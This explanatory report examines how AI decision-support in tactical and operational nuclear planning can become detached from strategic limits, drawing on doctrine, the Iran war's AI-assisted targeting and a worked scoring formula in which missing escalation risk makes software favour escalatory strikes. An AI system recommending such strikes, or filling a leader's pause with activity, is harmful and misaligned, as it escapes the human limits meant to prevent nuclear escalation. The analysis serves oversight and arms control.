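# AI in tactical and operational nuclear planning: how it can become detached from strategy and cause escalation

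## Levels of war, nuclear authority and escalation

Nuclear planning is the staff work in which armed forces decide in advance what a nuclear weapon might strike, which weapon they would use and how the order would reach the crew. Some of this work covers attacks on another country's homeland and long-range forces. Tactical and operational nuclear planning covers the nuclear weapons a commander might request in a regional war and the conventional campaign fought alongside them. Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) software in and around this work to propose targets, compare candidate plans and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Much of it is decision-support software, which describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions while a person formally decides.

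AI planning software can serve a commander's local aim well but fail to account for the purpose of the war or how a nuclear-armed opponent will respond. It is unclear how much closer this could bring a regional war to a nuclear exchange. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and there is no documented case of AI causing nuclear escalation, so the evidence consists of doctrine, history, simulations and a lot of inference.

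### From a leader's aim to a single strike

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, national leaders decide the aims of a war, its limits and the use of nuclear weapons. Suppose a coastal state with nuclear weapons starts attacking merchant ships in a strait. The president of another nuclear power decides to keep the strait open and forbids any attack on the coastal state's nuclear forces. Both the aim and the limit have to reach the people doing the fighting.

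At the operational level, a regional commander's staff turns the guidance into a campaign. It compares several courses of action (candidate plans) and chooses one: clear the mines, escort convoys, and destroy the anti-ship missile batteries along the coast. To apply the limit, the staff lists sites that nobody may strike and requires higher-level approval for any target near a known nuclear base.

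The tactical level covers single engagements. For example, a drone spots a truck-mounted missile launcher, and a strike cell orders an aircraft to destroy it before it drives off. The order gives coordinates, a weapon and a time, but not the president's instructions, which are reflected only in the no-strike list and the approval rule. If the launcher is of a type that can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles, whether the strike follows those instructions depends on whether that particular launcher carries nuclear missiles.

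The middle level is fairly recent; the US Army added it to its main operations manual in 1982 to connect tactical actions with military strategic objectives (LeFever, 2020, *Levels of Failure*). LeFever, a major writing at the US Marine Corps staff college, argues that officers later stretched the three-level model to cover the link between tactics and national policy, and that it covers this link poorly, partly because strategy now extends well beyond military affairs. One can accept this criticism without adopting LeFever's replacement model. The three levels describe who decides what, but they do not by themselves ensure that a limit set at the top reaches the bottom unchanged.

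### Theatre nuclear weapons

A theatre nuclear weapon is one that its owner intends for use within a region or on a battlefield. It is also called a "tactical" or "non-strategic" weapon, and both names suggest something small. The category is hard to define by physical properties.

Analysts usually start by using range to distinguish tactical from strategic nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the US and Russia customarily class weapons as tactical if their range is under 500 km for land-based missiles or under 600 km for weapons launched from aircraft or ships. But France classes all its deployed nuclear weapons as strategic, and China does the same with many that Americans or Russians would call tactical. Most analysts combine shorter range with lower explosive yield, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*. That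 definition excludes the W76-2, a lower-yield American warhead carried on the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile with intercontinental range. But Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, counts the W76-2 among the tactical weapons already in the US arsenal, alongside the B61-12 gravity bomb.

Yield does not reliably distinguish tactical weapons from strategic ones either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, puts typical tactical yields at 0.1 to 50 kilotons, so a tactical weapon can be more than three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 15 kilotons. The distinction therefore depends on intended use, which an opponent cannot determine by watching a missile in flight.

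Russia has far more theatre nuclear weapons than any other country. In March 2026 US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads: 2,600 for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for theatre weapons. It was the first time in more than three decades that the US government had disclosed such a total. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 1,794 theatre warheads but expresses no great confidence in the figure. Its closeness to STRATCOM's figure is weak corroboration, because the researchers, who work at the Federation of American Scientists, raised their estimate after STRATCOM published its total. Nearly all Russian theatre launchers are dual-capable, meaning they can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, so counting launchers does not yield a count of warheads.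 The researchers also warn that public figures come mainly from the US military, which leans towards the worst case, and that reports then cite one another in a circle.

The trend in Russia's stock of tactical nuclear weapons is somewhat more certain than the total. US estimates have fallen from 2,000 to 4,000 about fifteen years ago to 1,000 to 2,000 in recent years. The large increase that STRATCOM predicted five years ago has not appeared. Moscow says the weapons offset the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* notes, and has refused to negotiate limits on them.

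Analysts have long thought that Russia keeps its non-strategic nuclear warheads in central depots, apart from their launchers. If so, somebody has to order warheads out of storage before a field unit can fire one. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin spoke of holding non-strategic nuclear forces on constant alert, but Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether this meant launchers or warheads, and they have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps the two together.

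### Who may order nuclear use, and who writes the options

Release authority is the power to order the use of a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the President alone holds it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the President may consult advisers but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers may question whether an order is lawful, but this would probably lead to consultation and an amended order rather than a refusal. Outside analysts believe that in Russia only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have the briefcases used to authorise a launch, and that either the minister or the chief must co-sign the president's order. A state can also choose pre-delegation, in which its leader grants release authority to lower commanders in advance, under stated conditions.

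Leaders exercise their authority over nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment they use to receive warning and direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034.

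US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The definitions below follow *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an article by a retired US Air Force general. The last column relates each function to the invented strait described earlier.

| Function | What it covers | In the strait crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Moving bombers to a regional base |
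| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | Preparing an option against a naval base |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Tracking the coastal state's mobile missiles |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | The President's conference with advisers |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons, stop their use, or disable or destroy them | Sending an order to a submarine, or cancelling it |

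Shanahan objects to popular accounts' focus on decision-making because the President's choice is meant to come at the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems. The planning procedure supports this description.

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, sets out the steps in nuclear planning. The President issues guidance, the Secretary of Defense adds detail, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passes military guidance to the commands. STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate, vet and select targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency works out how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion. Weapons planners match yield and accuracy to the target and fix an aim point, and force planners fit the result to the aircraft, missiles and submarines available. The President decides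 only after these steps are complete.

A short calculation sits in the middle of the procedure. Planners first estimate the probability that a weapon arrives, by multiplying three others: that the weapon works, that it survives any enemy strike before launch, and that it gets through the defences. They multiply the answer by the probability that a weapon which arrives does the required damage. The product is the "damage expectancy":

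damage expectancy = (reliability × pre-launch survival × penetration) × probability of damage

With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, one weapon has about a 58% chance of achieving the intended effect. To improve the odds, a planner can assign a second weapon to the same target, which is called layering. If the two weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to about 83%, but a second nuclear explosion also becomes possible. The formula does not include the opponent's response. That has to be considered either in the guidance at the start or in the briefing at the end, where the President hears about the diplomatic and strategic implications as well as the military ones.

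An aide who stays close to the President carries a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The President can pick one or, if time permits, ask STRATCOM for something else. If missiles were already flying towards the United States, some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. The Congressional Research Service points out that a nuclear crisis that grew out of a regional war might allow much longer. Even with days to think, the President would still begin from plans and target lists that other people had drawn up.

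The Pentagon officials now revising US nuclear strategy clearly believe that the options a president is given matter. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, previewed a review that will recommend more limited nuclear options, meaning plans to use one or a few weapons for a bounded purpose. According to Liang, Colby reasoned that a president who has only catastrophic strategic options might well refuse to use any of them. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, said that more theatre launchers would make opponents slower to consider using such weapons themselves. The Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns for nuclear reductions, argues that this approach would make deterrence cheaper but increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation. The officials and the association disagree about the effect on an opponent, but they are close to agreeing that adding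 an option changes what a president is likely to do, even if the formal authority to use nuclear weapons does not change.

### Three kinds of escalation

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines nuclear escalation as a conventional war growing past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. Its 2025 paper on military AI uses the usual categories of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation.

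Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. If the coastal state's navy were collapsing, its leader might fire a single nuclear weapon at the opposing fleet, hoping to frighten the other side into a settlement.

In inadvertent escalation, one side also acts deliberately, but it does not expect the act to cross the opponent's threshold. For example, the strait commander might order the destruction of a coastal radar because it guides anti-ship missiles. If the same radar also helps warn the coastal state of nuclear attack, that state's leaders could conclude that the attack was meant to blind them before a nuclear first strike.

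Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a guidance fault that sends a conventional missile into a nuclear storage site, or a crew firing without orders. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidents, in which a state acts unintentionally, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts intentionally but unknowingly crosses an escalation threshold. They knew of no accidental war in the historical record, though they found cases of unintended escalation.

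These labels apply to individual acts, and a single crisis can involve more than one kind of escalation. The commander's side escalates inadvertently when it attacks the radar, while a nuclear reply to that attack would be deliberate escalation.

The opponent sets its own threshold for nuclear use, which makes the threshold hard to plan around. Under Russia's 2024 deterrence policy, the conditions for possible nuclear use include actions against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. They also include conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The wording on conventional aggression is broader than in the 2020 policy, which required a danger to the state's existence. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military changed its actual plans, and add that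 Putin may find ambiguity useful. A staff officer in a regional headquarters may be unable to tell from the policy which radars count as critical infrastructure.

### Decoupling

Decoupling occurs when strategic aims and limits no longer govern tactical or operational decisions. (NATO governments have long used the same word for a split between American and European security.) Decoupling can happen even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose the strait commander's software ranks coastal targets by the danger each poses to shipping and puts a missile battery first. The battery moved in last week, after the staff drew up its no-strike list, and it carries nuclear missiles as well as anti-ship ones. An authorized officer checks the list and approves the strike. The aircraft hits the battery, which makes shipping safer but violates the president's prohibition.

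The same thing can happen one level higher, where it does more damage. If a campaign plan calls for destroying the whole coastal radar network because that saves the most ships, every later strike order may follow the plan exactly even though the plan itself no longer serves its purpose. The case is different if a president understands the danger and orders the attack anyway, because the attack then follows from a strategic decision, though possibly a terrible one.

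Two better-known dangers are easy to confuse with decoupling. The first is a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state might automate parts of its launch procedure if it feared losing its second-strike force, the weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, which addresses this danger. In the strait, people hold release authority throughout, and the harm comes from conventional strikes that they approved.

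The second is a false warning of attack, in which sensors or their operators report missiles that do not exist. The United States received several such warnings during the Cold War. It now uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, to check whether an attack is under way. In the strait, the strikes are real, and the coastal state's sensors may be reporting them accurately. Its leaders could still misjudge the purpose of the strikes, and a second sensor would only confirm that the missiles had landed.

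Planning can become decoupled from strategy without computers. A paper target list can go out of date, and a hurried staff can lose sight of the reason for a campaign. The case against AI has to be that it makes such failures more frequent, faster or harder to notice. They may be harder to notice because, according to Shanahan, AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems may shape what nuclear decision-makers believe about a crisis without their knowing that AI played any part.

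## Where AI enters military and nuclear planning today

There is strong evidence that armed forces use AI in conventional operations, above all from the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The evidence is patchier for the systems that feed information into nuclear decisions. Evidence about AI in nuclear planning or the release of nuclear weapons consists mostly of commanders' general remarks, government pledges and warnings from outside experts. But conventional and nuclear planners follow much the same steps, so AI that works in one kind of planning could work in the other.

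### The planning cycle

A campaign staff works in a cycle, in which assessing the damage from one round of strikes begins the next round. The last column of the table lists the people who should apply the president's limits in the hypothetical strait crisis, where the orders were to keep the strait open and leave the coastal state's nuclear forces alone.

| Step | What goes in | What AI can do | What comes out | Who should apply the limits |
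|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | National aims and prohibitions | Search earlier orders, draft text | Written objectives and restrictions | The president and defence secretary |
| Target development | Images, intercepts, old target files | Detect objects, merge reports, rank sites | A ranked list with coordinates | Officers who vet targets, with experts on the opponent's nuclear forces |
| Matching weapons to targets | Target strength, weapon stocks | Estimate damage, propose pairings | A weapon and aim point for each target | Weapons planners and the regional commander |
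| Comparing courses of action | Candidate plans, estimates of the enemy | Generate, simulate and score plans | A recommended plan | The regional commander, who refers doubtful cases upward |
| Timing | Positions of forces, weather, fuel | Build and rebuild the timetable | A sequence of strikes | The commander, who protects any pause the president wants |
| Execution | Orders, live sensor data | Pair new targets with nearby weapons | Strikes | The officer who approves each strike |
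| Damage assessment | Images from before and after | Estimate damage, propose repeat strikes | A report and new targets | The commander and president |

Guidance is written in prose, so a language model can search hundreds of pages of standing orders and draft the regional commander's version of the president's instructions in minutes. Someone with the authority to interpret those instructions still has to approve the wording. For US nuclear weapons, the under secretary of defense for policy leads the writing of this guidance, according to *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll's written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, before he took over STRATCOM.

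In target development, an image-recognition program might flag a launcher-shaped vehicle on the coast, a second program might link it to a radio intercept from the same road, and a third might rank it ninth on a list of threats to shipping. People used to do each of these jobs and pass on the result. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes a US national commission's 2021 description of this older method, in which data passed in series from a sensor, through several people, to a platform that could shoot. The commission expected AI to automate some of the intermediate stages and later to replace the chain with something more like a web.

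Computers have long helped to match weapons with targets. The damage expectancy formula needs only multiplication, but the number of possible assignments grows quickly with the number of targets. With 40 targets and six types of weapon, there are more than 10³¹ ways to assign one type to each target. Software can search for the assignment that does the required damage with the fewest missiles, as readily for nuclear weapons as for conventional ones.

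A staff short of time may draw up only two or three courses of action by hand. Software can generate dozens, run each through a simulated battle and score it on ships saved, aircraft lost and days taken. Correll's answers list very different considerations for anyone recommending the use of strategic forces: the President's national security objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using them and of not using them, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. Only the posture of the forces is easy to quantify, so the commander has to weigh the others when comparing courses of action.

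Software is well suited to timetables because they change constantly. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, General Randall Reed of US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment, described using AI to predict from weather and sea conditions when a movement could speed up or might need another route. But a scheduling program that minimises idle time can also remove a deliberate delay. If the president wanted two quiet days after the first strikes so that the coastal state could accept terms, the program would fill those days with activity unless somebody had entered the pause as a rule.

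During execution, software can match a newly found launcher with the nearest armed aircraft while an officer decides whether to approve the strike. It can then compare images, estimate the damage and propose a second attack. The commander and the president have to judge whether the coastal state is any closer to reopening the strait, which a photograph of a wrecked launcher can't show.

### Conventional operations and the war with Iran

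The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military, covers several of these steps. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Defense Department programme that used AI to recognise objects in images. It now analyses classified material from satellites and other sources, and by early 2026 it also included Anthropic's language model Claude.

While the United States was preparing to attack Iran, Maven and Claude reportedly produced hundreds of possible targets, gave exact coordinates and ranked them by operational importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays these details from a Washington Post report based on people familiar with the programme. One of them said that combining Maven and Claude had shortened weeks of battlefield preparation to close to real time.

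American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every minute and a half. The total reached 13,000 after one month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Those figures measure the pace of the campaign, but not how many of the targets came from software or how many of its suggestions officers rejected.

The finer details come from a few unnamed people. The Pentagon did not respond to the Post's questions, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. There is much stronger evidence that AI played a part in the war. A senior Pentagon official said the military had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in attacks on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a Turkish news-agency report. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who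 study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning for Iran.

The military had also come to depend on the technology. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products after a dispute over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Agencies had six months to remove them, and the military kept using Claude meanwhile. One person told the Post that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the government could use its legal powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. A staff that has reorganised its work around a tool can't easily give it up in the middle of a war, which weakens any safeguard that depends on removing the tool.

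Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military was using targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The systems did not assess whether more and faster strikes would lead to strategic success, and Feldstein thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. This is one analyst's explanation, and the war could have gone badly for many reasons, but it fits former officials' view that the software largely did what its makers programmed it to do. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war does not directly show how a nuclear-armed opponent would react to strikes at this pace.

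On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) raises the strike when discussing the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. This is a good reason to examine how officers vet targets, but it does not establish that software picked the school.

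Besides Maven, which is a specialised system, the Pentagon has given almost all its staff access to general-purpose AI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial language models, beginning with a version of Google's Gemini. The site was for unclassified work at launch, but Shanahan's warning a few months earlier that AI could influence nuclear decisions unnoticed also applies to language models. If an officer uses one for an unrelated assessment, the result can feed into a broader assessment and then into nuclear planning, with no record that a model contributed. Shanahan considered this risk more immediate than it looks, because the models were still too brittle and opaque for intelligence work that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that does not ensure that their use is recorded.

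### Systems that feed nuclear decisions

Missile-warning networks already use semi-automated methods to detect and track launches, and people interpret the results. Agahi reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. More recently, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

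Such software could make nuclear war less likely. Agahi points out that AI could spot odd readings from a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes them for an attack. It could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. But it is harder to work out why someone fired a missile than to identify it, and Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context to judge the reason.

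Information about an opponent's nuclear forces can also guide a conventional attack on them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* examines "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. It argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that AI is increasingly part of the systems for predicting a nuclear launch and finding what to disable to prevent one. This is an inference from scattered records and doesn't establish how far the work has gone. A left-of-launch attack may use only conventional or cyber weapons, in which case rules on nuclear release would not cover it even though its targets are nuclear.

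STRATCOM has become more emphatic about its use of AI. In October 2024 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that advanced AI and data analysis would improve decisions and strengthen deterrence. In March 2026 Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Kimball quotes both statements.

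Correll told DefenseScoop in the joint interview that STRATCOM and Transportation Command were using AI to speed up planning for routes and for managing aircraft and other assets. Reed said that AI let Transportation Command give Correll options sooner, so that Correll could more quickly develop options for moving STRATCOM's own forces. Correll also said that AI was helping STRATCOM's staff to "accelerate decision loops". For strategic nuclear capabilities, Correll promised to be very deliberate about which technology the command used and to keep a human in the loop for decisions.

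These statements place AI very near nuclear planning but do not show that it chooses nuclear targets. A transport plan affects which bombers and tankers can be in position, and therefore which nuclear options look practical, even though it does not select targets. The term "decision loops" is too vague to show whether AI has a role in targeting, because it could refer to a maintenance schedule or a strike plan.

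### Nuclear planning and release

No state is known to let AI release a theatre nuclear weapon, or any other nuclear weapon. This is only limited reassurance, because a government that had automated part of its release procedure might well hide it. But statements by the United States, Russia and China all suggest that they have not done so.

In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Shanahan expected this to change over the following decade, and thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes potential gains from AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, provided that people still exercise judgement in critical decisions.

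Later accounts suggest that Shanahan's judgment already needs some qualification:

- In February 2026 Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, wrote that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports.
- In June, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work had continued all the same, and they gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example.
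- In September, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, and listed targeting and decision support among its uses.
- The same month Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems.

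The cybersecurity work is the most concrete of these examples. It puts AI inside NC3, but a program that detects network intruders does not choose what a weapon will strike. Kimball, an arms control advocate, names no system. Williams describes broad categories of work, many of which have already appeared in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. So AI has probably moved closer to nuclear planning since Shanahan wrote, but the public record still does not identify a particular system that selects nuclear targets or drafts nuclear options for a leader.

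Governments' pledges mostly concern the final decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball quotes related pledges from Russian and US reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia promises that human judgement will play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. The United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop nuclear use.

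The American wording covers the information that reaches the President as well as the launch itself. It requires a human somewhere in the process but does not exclude AI. A model could draft every option in the President's book and the process would still comply, as long as an officer reviewed the drafts. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 also allows for AI in NC3. It urges nuclear states to declare that NC3 systems which integrate AI will remain under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of automation.

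Russia has the best-known history of automating part of a nuclear response. During the Cold War the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official operating the system. This automated the pre-delegation, but a person still had to launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as fundamentally defensive, because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike. Perimeter is of little help in understanding theatre weapons, which a commander might request while the leadership was alive and in contact.

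Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could automate nuclear use for a more aggressive purpose. They asked British MPs and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the threat. Answers to an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real one, but they show why a leader might be tempted to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz present such a system as a possibility, not as something Russia is known to have built.

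Even less evidence is available for China. According to The Straits Times, its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the Iran war. This is evidence of how a senior Chinese official interprets American operations, but not of how the Chinese missile force uses its own software.

### Conventional-nuclear integration

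Conventional-nuclear integration means planning and running conventional and nuclear operations together. In answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll said that STRATCOM should keep revising its plans to integrate nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities, partly to convince China that the United States would continue to defend its allies. The military reason for integration is that if an opponent might fire a theatre nuclear weapon during a conventional campaign, the regional commander needs a plan for what happens next, and the president needs conventional as well as nuclear options for responding.

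Suppose the coastal state threatens to launch a nuclear missile from a tunnel complex. The president lifts the ban on striking nuclear forces for this one site and asks for options. A conventional missile might only block the entrance, while a nuclear bomb would probably destroy the complex. Both options start from the same target file, and both may need the same tankers and escort fighters. If the president chose the bomb, every other aircraft would have to leave the area by a set time, so the conventional and nuclear planners would have to share a timetable. Any software that builds it would be handling both kinds of mission.

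Some headquarters already have both conventional and nuclear responsibilities. US European Command, which would run an American campaign in Europe, is also responsible for the US nuclear weapons kept there. STRATCOM is seeking conventional hypersonic missiles for distant, defended and fleeting targets, and Correll argued that these would give planners more non-nuclear options in every phase of a conflict. In March 2026 he told senators that STRATCOM underpinned all the Pentagon's operational plans (Department of War, 2026). If the current US review adds limited nuclear options, regional staffs will have more of them to prepare.

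The Pentagon also wants to connect the two kinds of operations electronically. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is its effort to link sensors, headquarters and weapons across the armed services and with allies, so that, for example, an army battery could fire at a ship that an air force drone had found. The public summary of the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for this effort, then called JADC2, set out five lines of effort, one of which was to integrate nuclear command and control, including NC3, with the new network.

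Cotton said in 2024 that AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Kimball objects that joining the command systems would create entanglement, because a cyberattack on the conventional side might then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Kimball also fears that misconfigured software, written mainly for conventional operations, could lead to accidental nuclear use. Integration is a goal in a strategy document, but the public record does not establish how closely the two systems are linked today.

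Even a loose connection to conventional planning makes it harder to keep AI out of nuclear planning. AI software for conventional targeting might find a tunnel complex, estimate what is inside and rank it as the top threat to shipping, weeks before anyone considers a nuclear strike. When the president asks for options, the nuclear planners open the existing file. They can follow every rule on human control and still begin from a ranking that software produced for a different purpose.

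## How planning software can leave out strategic limits

In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang imagine two nuclear-armed countries in the first days of a war. One decides to make limited strikes on the other's conventional forces. Normally its staff would vet the plan for anything that might threaten the enemy's strategic forces, such as a strike on a radar or headquarters that serves both conventional and strategic forces. In this scenario, the staff draws up the plan with AI decision-support software. Klare and Liang accept that the software might do the job well, since it could assess options faster and consider more factors. But if its makers coded it badly, or trained it on incomplete or faulty data, it could give escalation too little weight and lead to strikes on the enemy's nuclear command system.

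Nobody in the scenario wants a nuclear war or disobeys an order. Klare and Liang fear that if the weapons are also partly autonomous, nobody will be watching for escalation. The scenario is conjecture, and no real case supports it. It also doesn't explain how a program that can handle more factors than a human staff would leave out the most important one. Some simple arithmetic shows that this could happen in two ways, which need different remedies.

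### A missing weight and a missing fact

Suppose that software in the strait crisis scores each plan with this invented formula:

score = D − λr

D is the expected military effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the chance that the coastal state's leaders will mistake the strikes for a nuclear attack. The harm from that mistake is λ (lambda), measured on the same scale as D. If λ is 1, the harm equals the benefit of complete military success.

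Plan A destroys the whole coastal radar network, with D = 0.90 and r = 0.10. Plan B spares the radars that may also warn of nuclear attack, with D = 0.80 and r = 0.01. The table gives their scores for several values of λ, first with the true risks and then with both risks recorded as zero.

| λ | Plan A, true r | Plan B, true r | Plan A, r = 0 | Plan B, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
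| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100 | −9.10 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With the true risks, plan A scores higher when 0.90 − 0.10λ is greater than 0.80 − 0.01λ, or when λ is below about 1.11. A weight of 1.11 treats a mistake that could start a nuclear war as only slightly more important than one successful campaign against some radars. If the software recommends plan A when given the correct risks, someone has set the weight far too low or left it out. The president, or someone acting for the president, can correct this by supplying a weight.

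If the software records r as zero for both plans, A ranks higher whatever the value of λ. Even if the president told the staff that nuclear escalation is the worst outcome imaginable, and engineers set λ to a billion, the program would still multiply λ by zero. The software is missing a fact about the coastal state, and no instruction from the president can replace it.

The same problem arises whenever both plans have the same recorded risk, even if that risk isn't zero. The plans tie when λ equals the difference in D divided by the difference in r, so if r is the same for both, no value of λ can change their ranking. A cautious staff that enters a default risk of 5% for every plan will still get plan A.

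A flat prohibition has the same problem. A no-strike list works like an infinite λ, but only for the sites on it, and somebody has to know that a site belongs there. Software that ranks only the plans it receives also leaves out the option of not striking. When λ is 100, it would rank plan B above plan A, even though both score below zero and the president would do better to call off the strikes.

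Real planning software may contain no such formula. If an officer asks a language model to compare two courses of action, the weight it gives to escalation depends on its training and on the wording of the request, and nobody can look up λ. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, gives a hypothetical example of how the wording matters. A planner tells an AI system to maximise the probability of destroying one target with nuclear weapons, with no other conditions. The resulting plan destroys the target but creates a cloud of dust and fallout that ruins nuclear missions against nearby targets. This damage is purely military and falls on the planner's own side. A planner who can forget to mention it can easily forget to mention the risk of escalation, which depends on how foreign leaders interpret an explosion.

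### How the risk drops out

Planning software can count a risk as zero even when nobody believes it is zero. Often the staff doesn't know what else a target does. The coastal state has reasons to hide which of its radars serve its nuclear forces. The president's intelligence services may have found out, but they may keep the answer in files that neither the targeting staff nor the software's makers can open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) lists such classification barriers among the reasons adequate data are often unavailable, along with corrupted data, difficulties in collecting information and deception by an opponent's AI. An empty field in a database can mean either that analysts found no link to nuclear forces or that they never looked for one. A program that adds up the recorded dangers will treat both as zero.

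Herbert Lin describes a similar danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that provide targeting data for conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support nuclear forces, the side that loses them may conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under threat. This could happen even though the system identified the satellites its makers intended and had no role in nuclear command.

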